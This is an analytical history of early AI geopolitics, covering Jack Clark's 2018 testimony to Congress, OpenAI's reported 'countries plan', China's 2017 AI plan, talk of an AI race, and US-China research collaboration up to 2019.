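On 18 April 2018, Clark testified to a US House of Representatives subcommittee on information technology. This testimony is much firmer evidence than a recollection because it records what OpenAI wanted politicians to hear at the time. Clark made three recommendations, on ethical norms, the workforce and the measurement of AI progress.

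Clark began with norms, meaning shared expectations about what responsible researchers do. He wanted researchers, companies and policymakers to develop them together, and OpenAI also wanted developers around the world to know and use AI safety techniques. His main worry was misuse. He described "deepfakes", in which people used AI to place a celebrity's face on a performer in a pornographic film, and warned that the same method could produce political propaganda. He also cited a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had recently published with other organisations. In one of its scenarios, an attacker used a cleaning robot to deliver a bomb.

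Clark doubted that governments could stop this with their usual controls, because AI was software that spread easily, ran on ordinary computers, and had developers all over the world. He wanted developers to examine their own work as an attacker would and to think carefully before releasing anything that others could easily misuse. He wanted the government to host the discussion and adopt the resulting norms for its own use of AI. He offered to help by running a workshop in Washington on malicious uses.

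Clark cited research on bias as evidence that norms work. When outsiders showed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, the operators had usually changed them without being legally required to. But those operators had public reputations to protect, while a criminal or a foreign intelligence service has little reason to care about a norm among researchers. Clark's remedy could make dangerous tools harder to obtain, but it could do little about people who already had them. His point about ordinary computers also became less true as the most capable systems came to depend on specialised chips, which the United States later put under export controls.

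Clark said that the number of American job advertisements asking for AI skills had grown 4.5 times since 2013, and that universities could not train people fast enough. Between 2011 and 2018, applications for AI doctorates at the University of California at Berkeley rose from 474 to 2,229, while admissions rose from 13 to 46. Clark asked the government to pay for more doctoral places (including places for foreign students), to support companies that grew out of university research, and to retrain workers whose jobs might disappear. Forecasters disagreed about whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created. For 2020, the World Economic Forum expected 7 million jobs lost and 2 million created, while the research firm Gartner expected 1.8 million lost and 2.3 million created.

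Third, he recommended that the government learn to measure AI for itself. Clark also worked on the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field, and he listed some gaps, such as the lack of standard tests for robots and of assessments of whether AI was ready for use in healthcare. He proposed public competitions, including some on the safety and predictability of AI systems, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the measurement work. He also told the legislators that, however well-meaning he and the other speakers were, the surest way to get a correct view of a subject was to study it themselves.

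Clark intended all three recommendations to promote norms that researchers everywhere would share and to help the United States lead. He argued that success in these areas would let the United States lead AI development, and that this lead would let it coordinate the world's response. He warned that if the United States neglected basic research, it might lose the chance to shape "both national and global regulations and norms".

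An American lead could make coordination easier in some ways. A country with the best researchers and the most advanced companies can set standards that others find convenient to adopt, and foreign developers who want to work with those companies may have to meet them. But other governments may not believe that American leadership benefits everyone. If they respond by trying to catch up, coordination becomes harder, even if the United States sought the lead to gain influence for that purpose. Clark did not discuss how another major power might react, and he never mentioned China in his testimony, although the Chinese government had announced its own goal of leadership nine months earlier.

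When Clark asked Congress for research money as a witness in 2018, China's plan was an obvious argument, but he did not use it. He wrote about the entire world benefiting, and he described American leadership as a way to bring that about. Combining leadership with cooperation was probably easier then than it became later, because few people had yet asked politicians to choose between them.

OpenAI stood to gain from much of what Clark proposed. More doctoral students would give it more potential recruits, and norms that researchers helped to write would suit a laboratory better than rules imposed after a scandal. Clark said openly that early work on norms could spare the country "reactive regulation", but he also thought norms could become templates for later laws. His third recommendation went somewhat against the company's interest, since a government that could measure AI would depend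 less on what OpenAI told it. This makes it more likely that Clark believed what he said in the testimony.

He attached OpenAI's charter, which has the same double aim. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was closer to AGI and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that campaigning for safety would not be enough. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and cared about safety. The charter left the details to later agreements, so no rival could have relied on the promise in 2018.

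### Page Hedley's proposal and the "countries plan"

The main account of what OpenAI's leaders discussed privately in 2017 comes from an investigation of Sam Altman that The New Yorker published in April 2026. Its reporters read internal documents and spoke to more than a hundred people with direct knowledge of how Altman did business.

According to the magazine, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a former public-interest lawyer named Page Hedley in 2017 as the laboratory's policy and ethics adviser. In an early presentation to executives, Hedley described how OpenAI might prevent a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories. The coalition would eventually work with an international body, which the magazine compares to NATO, to make sure the technology was deployed safely.

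This was one of the more ambitious ideas discussed in these years, since a coalition with real powers would have gone well beyond the Partnership on AI. The comparison with NATO raises a difficulty, because NATO is an alliance of some states against possible attack by others. A coalition that left out China or Russia might have encouraged the race that Hedley wanted to avoid. The New Yorker does not report which countries he had in mind.

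Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman did not see how the proposal would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept returning to how to raise money and how to win. According to several interviews and contemporary records cited by the magazine, Brockman suggested instead that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. People inside OpenAI came to call this the "countries plan".

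Clark told the magazine that Brockman's aim was to set up "basically, a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by choosing the selfish option whatever the other does, but if both choose it, both end up worse off than if they had held back. For example, two countries might be deciding whether to pay a laboratory for access to a powerful AI system. The scores below are only an illustration, with 4 as the best result.

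| | Country B pays | Country B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Country A pays | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 1 |
| Country A refuses | A gets 1, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by paying. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B pays, and 4 instead of 3 if B refuses. B faces the same choice, so both pay the laboratory and get 2, although each would have had 3 if neither had paid. Such a plan works only if each government fears what the other would do with the technology, which gives the laboratory a reason to encourage that fear.

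In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, danger grows as competing teams care more about losing. Hedley's proposal was meant to lower the stakes of losing, whereas the countries plan, as its critics describe it, would have raised money by increasing them.

OpenAI rejects this description. Its representative told the magazine that people had discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations, such as an International Space Station for AI. The representative called any stronger interpretation "utterly ridiculous". Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments.

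In both accounts, OpenAI discussed arrangements involving several countries, but the accounts differ on what would happen to a country that stayed out. A country that does not contribute to a space station misses some research and prestige, but its neighbours' contributions don't threaten it. It therefore faces no dilemma and can decide whether the project is worth the price. In the table, by contrast, A's score for refusing falls from 3 to 1 once B pays. Clark recalled that the plan would make it "kind of dangerous" not to give OpenAI money, which fits a bidding war better than a space station.

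Hedley hoped the executives would drop the idea. According to the magazine, which cites several people involved and documents from the time, they instead seemed to grow more excited about it and discussed it with at least one potential donor. A junior researcher remembered hearing the details at a company meeting and thinking the plan was insane. OpenAI abandoned the plan later that month, after several employees had talked about quitting. Hedley believed that Altman cared more about the prospect of losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers.

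There is good evidence that the discussions took place, because the magazine relies on documents and several witnesses, and OpenAI concedes that there were talks about countries. How serious the plan became is less certain, since executives can be enthusiastic about an idea for a few weeks without intending to carry it out. The evidence about motives is the weakest, because it comes mostly from people who opposed the plan. Hedley was describing the defeat of his own proposal, and Clark now works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But OpenAI and Brockman have at least as strong an interest in a harmless explanation. The magazine discloses that its owner licenses content to OpenAI, which, if anything, would be a reason to treat the company gently.

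Retellings don't add to this evidence. For example, PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* quotes the magazine's account and OpenAI's denial.

Policy staff tried to influence their own employer as well as politicians. They had limited authority, but they could explain how a government might react, and because talent was scarce, their colleagues could put pressure on the company by threatening to leave. Clark recalls telling Altman in October 2018 that he could not sit on the advisory board of Neom, a city that Saudi Arabia's crown prince planned to build. Saudi agents had killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi earlier that month. Altman at first defended joining the board, according to Clark, but later left it.

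Altman kept seeking international backing after the countries plan. In January 2018 he held an "AGI weekend" at a Los Angeles hotel. Guests included Nick Bostrom, the Emirati official Omar Al Olama and at least seven billionaires. According to The New Yorker, the organisers told guests who worried about safety that they would discuss how society might prepare for AGI, while the investors arrived expecting pitches. Altman closed the meeting by proposing a global cryptocurrency that holders could eventually exchange for time on OpenAI's AGI. Amodei wrote in his notes that the idea was absurd and wondered whether Vladimir Putin would end up with some of the tokens.

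Some of Hedley's approach survived in the charter that Clark gave to Congress. Amodei has said he began drafting it in early 2018 and pressed Altman and Brockman to include the promise to assist a rival. That promise covered competition between laboratories but not how OpenAI should deal with competing governments.

### Altman's reported claim about a Chinese project

The New Yorker also reports that Altman met US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 and told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He reportedly said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When the officials asked for evidence, he answered that he had "heard things". According to the magazine, he made the claim at several meetings, and after one of them he promised to send evidence to an official but never did. The official investigated, concluded that there was no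 evidence of such a project, and called the claim a "sales pitch".

Altman told the magazine that he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way, so he may have said something milder. China's plan to lead the world in AI was public by late July, and a briefing that summer could reasonably have mentioned it. But that plan covered a whole industry, and only a crash programme to build AGI would have justified the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

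This story has weaker support than the countries plan. The magazine cites no recording or minutes of the meetings and does not name the official, so outsiders cannot judge the official's position or motives. Musk and Brockman's emails from July 2017 make parts of the story more plausible, since they show the laboratory's leaders thinking about both China and government support, but the emails do not mention a secret Chinese AGI project.

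Altman had been using the Manhattan Project comparison since 2015, and the magazine reports that he adapted it to his listeners. He reportedly used it to urge intelligence officials to move quickly and fund OpenAI, and to argue for caution and international coordination when he spoke with people who worried about safety. If that is right, politicians and researchers who met him in 2017 could have come away with opposite ideas of what he wanted.

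Clark's silence about China in his testimony the following April therefore shows only what OpenAI chose to tell the American government in public. A company can give a cooperative message in an open hearing and a competitive one in a private meeting, and the private one is much harder to check. The intelligence official at least had the means to investigate a claim about a foreign programme, whereas the MPs who toured DeepMind had to rely largely on their hosts. By 2025 OpenAI was making its case about China openly, in a submission to the White House.

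## 2017 and 2018: national strategies and the first talk of an arms race

People were publicly calling AI a race by mid-2017, early in the period that some participants remember as cooperative. That July, Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) reported China's new national AI plan under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S." Verity Harding, who was working at DeepMind at the time, later said in the University of Cambridge's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023) that AI had been on the geopolitical agenda "in a significant way since around 2017".

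### AlphaGo and Beijing

Go is an ancient Chinese board game that still has great prestige in China. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top player, in China in May 2017. According to Axios, Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat.

Commentators, including Jack Clark of OpenAI, soon called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a huge research effort in 1957. In *Import AI Issue 52*, an edition of his newsletter, Clark (2017) wrote that AlphaGo had helped to provoke the Chinese plan. He also warned that the United States kept cutting its science funding and might lose its technical lead in some areas. His testimony to Congress nine months later left out China, probably on purpose, since he had already made this argument in print.

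Most of the direct evidence that the matches influenced Beijing comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government and spoke to The New York Times. They said the defeats played a role in the government's ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI when a western machine beat*. An article carried by CNAS (2017), a Washington security think tank, made the stronger claim that the games had "galvanized" Chinese politicians, but it relied on the same two professors.

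The timing suggests that the second match did not prompt the plan. Ke Jie lost his last game on 27 May, and the State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan on 8 July. Six weeks is very little time to write a plan covering computer chips, courts, farming and care for the elderly. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, called the plan "much-anticipated", so observers had been expecting it for some time.

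The Seoul match is a more plausible trigger, since it took place sixteen months before the plan. But Beijing was already promoting AI by then. In May 2016 the government issued a three-year AI plan to carry out State Council guidance from 2015, according to *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation from CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily well before the government set its targets. In February 2017, three months before Ke Jie's defeat, *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?*, by Wu, Wang and Pan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described AI as an increasingly popular focus in China and cited state investment as evidence.

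AlphaGo therefore probably helped officials who already favoured AI win it more money and attention. It may also have changed how they justified the spending. The 2016 plan presented AI as a source of economic growth, whereas the State Council's 2017 plan also emphasised international competition and national security. Foreign governments may also have contributed to this change. The State Council observed that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy, and the Obama administration had published its two AI documents only nine months earlier. American officials had recommended more exchange with other countries, but they may have given China a reason to compete.

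### China's plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which had three deadlines. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to build a first-mover advantage for China, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Rules |
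|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion | More than 1 trillion | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | More than 400 billion | More than 5 trillion | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's security |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China as the main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion | More than 10 trillion | More complete laws, norms and policies |

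The plan's numerical targets are for industry, and the target for the core industry rises almost sevenfold in ten years. The State Council also acknowledged that China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents on AI but lacked high-end chips, enough leading researchers and major original results in basic theory. Chinese officials thought they were catching up, though many Americans read the plan as a challenge from an equal.

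The State Council warned that AI could eliminate jobs, invade privacy and strain international relations. It wanted development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and proposed ways to trace who was responsible for a system's actions, a shared platform for testing AI products, and tougher penalties for the abuse of data. It gave priority to safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, partly so that companies could put them into use quickly.

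The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so these passages are broader than an English reader might expect. The State Council also hoped that AI would detect changes in group psychology and help maintain social stability.

In the plan, the State Council also promised to take an active part in global AI governance and to deepen cooperation on laws and international rules. It mentioned "robot alienation" as a shared problem to study, apparently meaning robots that turn against human purposes. It supported new international AI organisations and jointly written standards, and invited foreign companies to open research centres in China.

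These offers had no deadline, named partner or budget. Some of the international measures also served China's competitive aims, since the State Council wanted Chinese companies to buy foreign firms and take the lead in writing technical standards. By Downs and colleagues' test, the plan committed China to very little cooperation beyond what it would have wanted anyway. But it gave foreign officials a public statement they could have tried to hold Beijing to.

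Many Americans paid more attention to the rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017 and this plan. It cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, that compared the technological contest to the space race. In April 2018, eight days before Clark spoke to Congress about AI as a matter of shared norms, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Facebook was then facing a scandal over users' data, which gave him an obvious reason to discourage regulation.

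### Putin's remark

On 1 September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told a televised audience of schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The line became one of the period's most quoted statements about AI. By April 2019, CNAS's *Killer Apps* described the view behind it as commonplace in the world's capitals.

Most people who quoted Putin left out that he also said it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly in AI, and that he promised Russia would share its knowledge with the world if it became the leader, as it did with nuclear technology. The promise was probably less generous than it sounded, because Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad but does not give away its nuclear weapons. Still, Putin spoke of both leading and sharing, much as Clark did for the United States the following spring.

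Three days later, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority would be the most likely cause of a third world war. Yet in July he had cited China's plan to argue that OpenAI, his own laboratory, should change course and move faster.

### Canada, France and Britain

Canada's strategy aimed mainly to keep talented researchers in the country. In March 2017 the government set aside C$125 million, much of it for research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Canadian universities had trained some of the pioneers of deep learning, and American companies were hiring them. The strategy also funded research on AI's effects on society, but it did not propose any common rules for other countries to accept.

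France was more openly competitive. In March 2018 President Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022, after a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. Villani chose health, transport, the environment and defence as priority sectors and devoted much of the report to ethics. In an interview that spring, Macron presented ethics as a reason to compete. He argued that a country had to take part in the AI revolution itself if it wanted to protect its own approach to privacy and individual freedom.

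Britain hoped to make ethics part of its appeal to investors. The government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017, and in April 2018 it agreed an AI "sector deal" worth about £1 billion with industry. Prime Minister Theresa May said at Davos that she wanted Britain to lead the world in deciding how to deploy AI safely and ethically. The Lords' Artificial Intelligence Committee proposed five principles for a code that other countries might also adopt. These aims were compatible with international cooperation, although a country that wants common rules may also want to write them itself.

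The British investor Ian Hogarth argued in his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* that rapid progress in machine learning could create instability between states. Five years later the British government put him in charge of its taskforce on AI safety.

### Kai-Fu Lee's "AI Superpowers"

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* (2018) brought the idea of a two-country contest to a wide audience. Lee had run Google's business in China and now headed Sinovation, a venture-capital fund. In an extract that the Asia Society published, he described Ke Jie's defeat as the event that set off Beijing's effort to match American abilities. The South China Morning Post quoted him comparing the government's plan to President Kennedy's speech about landing a man on the Moon.

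Lee expected China to do well because it had plenty of data, determined entrepreneurs, a growing number of AI engineers and a helpful government. In another extract, he reported that Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, overtaking American investors for the first time. He presented this as a response to the government's call. But the plan came out in late July, so part of that year's investment must have had other causes. Venture funding also excludes most of the research that large companies such as Google fund themselves.

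He stood to gain financially from confidence in Chinese AI, although he knew the industry in both countries unusually well. His book was less warlike than its title. He described a contest mostly between companies, and he thought the gravest danger was job losses and the inequality that would follow inside each country.

### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the language of a race

By then two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had written about the risks of this language. They finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in November 2017, ten weeks after Putin's remark, and presented it at a conference on AI and ethics in early 2018. The paper shared the best paper award, which was sponsored by the companies' joint body, the Partnership on AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award*.

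Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers. The first is that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments feel insecure and leaves less room for slow, open discussion of how to use AI well. It may also persuade governments to start racing. The second is an actual race, which is dangerous whoever wins, since competitors may neglect safety and governance or even come into conflict. The third is that someone wins and gains too much power over everyone else.

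Each danger needs a different remedy. If talk of a race is the problem, politicians and journalists can describe AI more carefully. If companies and states are actually racing, they will also need agreements that they can verify. But agreements on safety standards would not prevent a careful winner from dominating the rest. *Racing to the Precipice*, which models teams that trade safety for speed, covers only the second danger.

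Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested instead describing AI as a shared priority for the good of the world. They also saw a practical reason for countries to cooperate as they began to use AI where failures could kill people. They wanted AI researchers to help change the discussion, which was reasonable because companies and governments depended heavily on a small number of experts.

The proposal was weak because it was so easy to adopt. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, and a government that feared falling behind could adopt the language of the common good without changing its plans, as the State Council had arguably done already. In slides for a later talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, gave more weight to the variety of competitions. He quoted both Putin and the Chinese plan, but listed contests over talent, business and emerging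 markets alongside military ones and noted that competition can drive innovation. In 2025 he returned to the danger of describing AI development as a race.

### How common race language was

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), the largest count of language about an AI race in these years, gives a less dramatic picture than the headlines. It searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then looked for four common ways of presenting AI, which it called frames. An article counted as using the competition frame if a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

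| Frame | Occurrences, 2012 to 2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, and it appeared more often as coverage of AI grew. About 43 per cent of its occurrences came in 2020 alone. But its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, fell and then levelled out. The 2020 share was close to the nine-year average of about 1.4 per cent. More than 95 per cent of AI articles used none of the four frames.

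These figures do not show journalists switching from writing about cooperation to writing about a race after 2017. However, the count is a poor measure of rivalry between states, because the competition frame also includes companies competing for customers or staff. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the frame's 1,702 occurrences, or 30 per cent. In articles with this frame, AI companies made up 36 per cent of the organisations mentioned and foreign governments 1.4 per cent. A steady total could therefore hide a shift from business competition to geopolitics. The 20-character rule also misses articles that describe a race at length without putting the key words close together.

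*Mainframes*, an earlier study by the same research centre, CSET, looked at why people used the language, covering more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019. Most uses of the competition frame explained events, but a growing share urged someone to act or criticised the frame itself. Americans who used it to urge action came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Those from other countries came most often from the French and Russian governments, which fits what Macron and Putin were saying.

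*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, used a language model to classify how the two countries described each other in more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents from 2001 to 2025. It found that they came to see each other as rivals at different times, and that American doubts about China's intentions steadily gave way to a belief that China was a competitor or wanted to change the international order. The study is not specifically about AI, but it suggests that the arguments over AI were part of a broader change in relations.

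### Economic and military contests

Canada and Britain treated AI almost entirely as an economic contest. France mostly did too, although Villani's inclusion of defence gave its strategy a military element.

China also put the economy first. Its plan was mostly about industry and public services, and *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), a lecture to members of the national legislature, was about innovation and social impact. But the State Council also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their work, and AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment. American defence planners could reasonably fear that any advance by a Chinese company would reach the armed forces.

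Russia was the clearest case of a government that saw AI mainly in military terms. It had a much smaller technology industry than the United States or China, and it aimed to make 30 per cent of its military force robotic by 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*.

Many commentators treated these different contests as one. Johnson (2018), in *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons*, described China's national AI programme as a new front in "an increasingly worrisome arms race". By contrast, CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many arms races instead of a single one between Washington and Beijing, because AI is general-purpose software that many countries can develop.

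The United States had no single view of AI. The Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2018 made competition with China and Russia its main concern and listed AI among the technologies that would decide future wars. The White House took an economic approach, and at a meeting in May 2018 it promised technology companies not to burden them with rules. In August 2018 Congress passed an export law that covered emerging technologies with both commercial and military uses. The White House and the Pentagon did not publish their own AI strategies until early 2019.

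## 2018 to 2020: American, European and Chinese AI researchers work together

Exchange between American and Chinese AI researchers was close to its peak when their governments began treating AI as a contest. In October 2018, two months after Congress passed a law on exports of emerging technologies, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI. By then, American and Chinese researchers were writing far more papers together than in 2010. In 2019, a group of Chinese academics published principles that warned against a harmful AI race.

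### Baidu joins and leaves the Partnership on AI

When Baidu joined, the Partnership on AI had three working groups: one on jobs and the economy, one on safety-critical AI, and one on fairness, transparency and accountability. Baidu's AI leaders were to join these groups and contribute to their research. Ya-Qin Zhang, Baidu's president, said that safety "should not be an afterthought" and that the company hoped to learn from its international peers. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, said any conversation about the future of AI without China was "incomplete". She and her colleagues planned to recruit more Chinese members.

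Baidu also had commercial reasons to join. According to CNN's *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI*, Baidu's self-driving car unit was partly based in Silicon Valley and had attracted Ford and BMW as partners. A reputation for safety would help persuade foreign carmakers to trust its software. But the politics were already awkward, because the Trump administration was accusing Beijing of stealing American technology and China banned some of the companies Baidu was joining.

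Baidu was a member for less than two years. *Wired* reported its departure in June 2020, and some suggested the reason was financial. Clark (2020) found that puzzling in *Import AI 202*. He described the Partnership's fees as relatively small and put Baidu's 2019 net income at almost $1 billion. He noted rising tension between the United States and China, but cited no evidence that either government had asked Baidu to leave.

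Baidu could afford the fees, but a company may cancel even a cheap membership if it gets little from it, especially during a pandemic. The political explanation rests mostly on timing, since the US government had by then put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

Baidu kept some ties with American organisations. On 30 June 2020 the Open Invention Network (2020), a community based in North Carolina whose members agree not to use certain patents against one another, announced that Baidu had joined. Protection from lawsuits benefits a company more directly than discussing ethics does, so Baidu's decision to join fits either explanation. Table.Media's *Baidu forms AI alliance with DiDi, Huawei and Megvii* (2021) reports that a year later Baidu was leading an alliance of 36 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Megvii. That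 alliance was for developing AI applications together, so it did not replace the Partnership as a place to discuss safety with foreigners.

Clark worried more about the effect of Baidu's departure than its cause. The United States and China already had largely separate internet companies and were beginning to develop separate hardware. He asked where they could hold discussions if not in a body like the Partnership.

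### Joint research and its numbers

Researchers also worked together in American companies' laboratories in China. Microsoft had run Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing since 1998, and Google announced an AI centre in the city in December 2017. Such laboratories gave Chinese scientists experience with an American employer, and some of those scientists later led Chinese companies. Kai-Fu Lee, the author of *AI Superpowers*, founded the Microsoft laboratory, and Ya-Qin Zhang ran it before he moved to Baidu.

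*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of papers from leading AI conferences, ranks Microsoft Research Asia first among companies with 612 papers, ahead of Alibaba with 544. Most counts of American-Chinese collaboration use authors' addresses, so they would leave out a paper by a Microsoft employee in Beijing and a professor at Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, unless it also had an author in the United States.

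According to Stanford's AI Index, the number of joint papers by American and Chinese researchers grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, but by only 2.1 per cent in the last of those years. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025. They call 2017 to 2021 a period of "peak collaboration amid geopolitical strain" and date the split into two camps to 2022. Zhang told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019.

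*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers nearly 500,000 papers published between 1990 and 2021, reports that American researchers became more inclined to collaborate with China, while China's rate of collaboration with the United States fell slightly after 2017. Both can happen if China's total output grows faster. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 papers, including 100 joint ones, a rate of 10 per cent. If joint papers then rise to 130, American papers to 1,100 and Chinese papers to 1,600, the American rate rises to about 12 per cent and the Chinese rate falls to about 8 per cent. The fall in China's rate is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers were withdrawing from joint work.

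China did not depend on American partners for most of its AI research. According to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), Chinese authors wrote more than 70 per cent of their AI papers without foreign co-authors. After 2018 they were also first authors on more than three-quarters of the papers they wrote with Americans. The first author has usually done most of the work, so Americans probably gained at least as much from these projects as they gave.

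American and Chinese researchers still work together, but on a small share of the most prominent research. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports that 141 (about 3 per cent) of the 5,290 papers presented in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had authors from institutions in both countries. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which uses data up to 2024, reports that China was still the most frequent foreign partner of American AI researchers.

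Political pressure probably explains part of the slowdown. The first Trump administration's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, at first mainly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties in grant applications, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people now worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. But the pandemic also stopped most travel in 2020, just after the peak Zhang identified, and publication counts alone can't separate the two causes.

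In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS linked their handbook to a broad American sanctions database, a rule that appeared to exclude companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. They apologised and reversed it four days later, explaining that they had meant a narrower list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, had responded by refusing to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference as achievements when it assesses scientists, and it kept that policy after the reversal. Some Chinese researchers decided not to submit papers because they feared that submitting would damage their careers at home.

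Fewer joint papers may mean worse science. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* reaches the conclusion in its title, although this may partly be because the best researchers find it easiest to attract foreign partners. Counts of joint papers are only a rough guide to cooperation on AI safety because they cover every kind of AI research. A joint paper on facial recognition counts as much as one on preventing accidents, and may give both governments more to compete over if it leads to a better system.

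### The Beijing principles of May and June 2019

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019, three days after the OECD issued its own. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text the same day.

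The text has fifteen principles on research, use and governance. Under the heading "Harmony and Cooperation", Zeng and his colleagues called for cooperation between organisations and regions "so as to avoid malicious AI race". They also encouraged continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and planning to keep such systems beneficial. At the launch, Zeng told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that the principles reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society" (*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019). Xinhua's English-language service published the remark, so at least part of the intended audience was foreign.

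Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu, discussed his company's AI principles on 26 May 2018, twelve days before Google published its own, according to the timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019).

A second Chinese text followed on 17 June 2019. It was closer to official policy because a national committee of experts on AI governance wrote it. The English version, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), lists eight principles, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and systems that are "secure/safe and controllable". The committee wanted international dialogue and a broad consensus on standards, but "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", so a government could accept this without changing anything at home.

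The table sets both texts beside the Asilomar principles of 2017, which Western researchers mostly wrote and signed.

| | Asilomar, January 2017 | Beijing principles, May 2019 | Expert committee, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | Cooperate to avoid a "malicious" race | Encourage "open and orderly competition" |
| Very advanced AI | Several principles, including one on superintelligence | Names AGI and superintelligence as subjects for research | Study the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" |
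| Human rights | Systems should be compatible with them | AI should respect privacy, dignity, freedom and rights | Respect rights while safeguarding "societal security" |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The Beijing principles come closest to Asilomar on the dangers of a race, but they are less precise. The Asilomar text warns developers against neglecting safety standards. The Beijing principles warn against a "malicious" race, which could permit almost any race, since few governments would describe their own motives that way. The expert committee did not mention a race.

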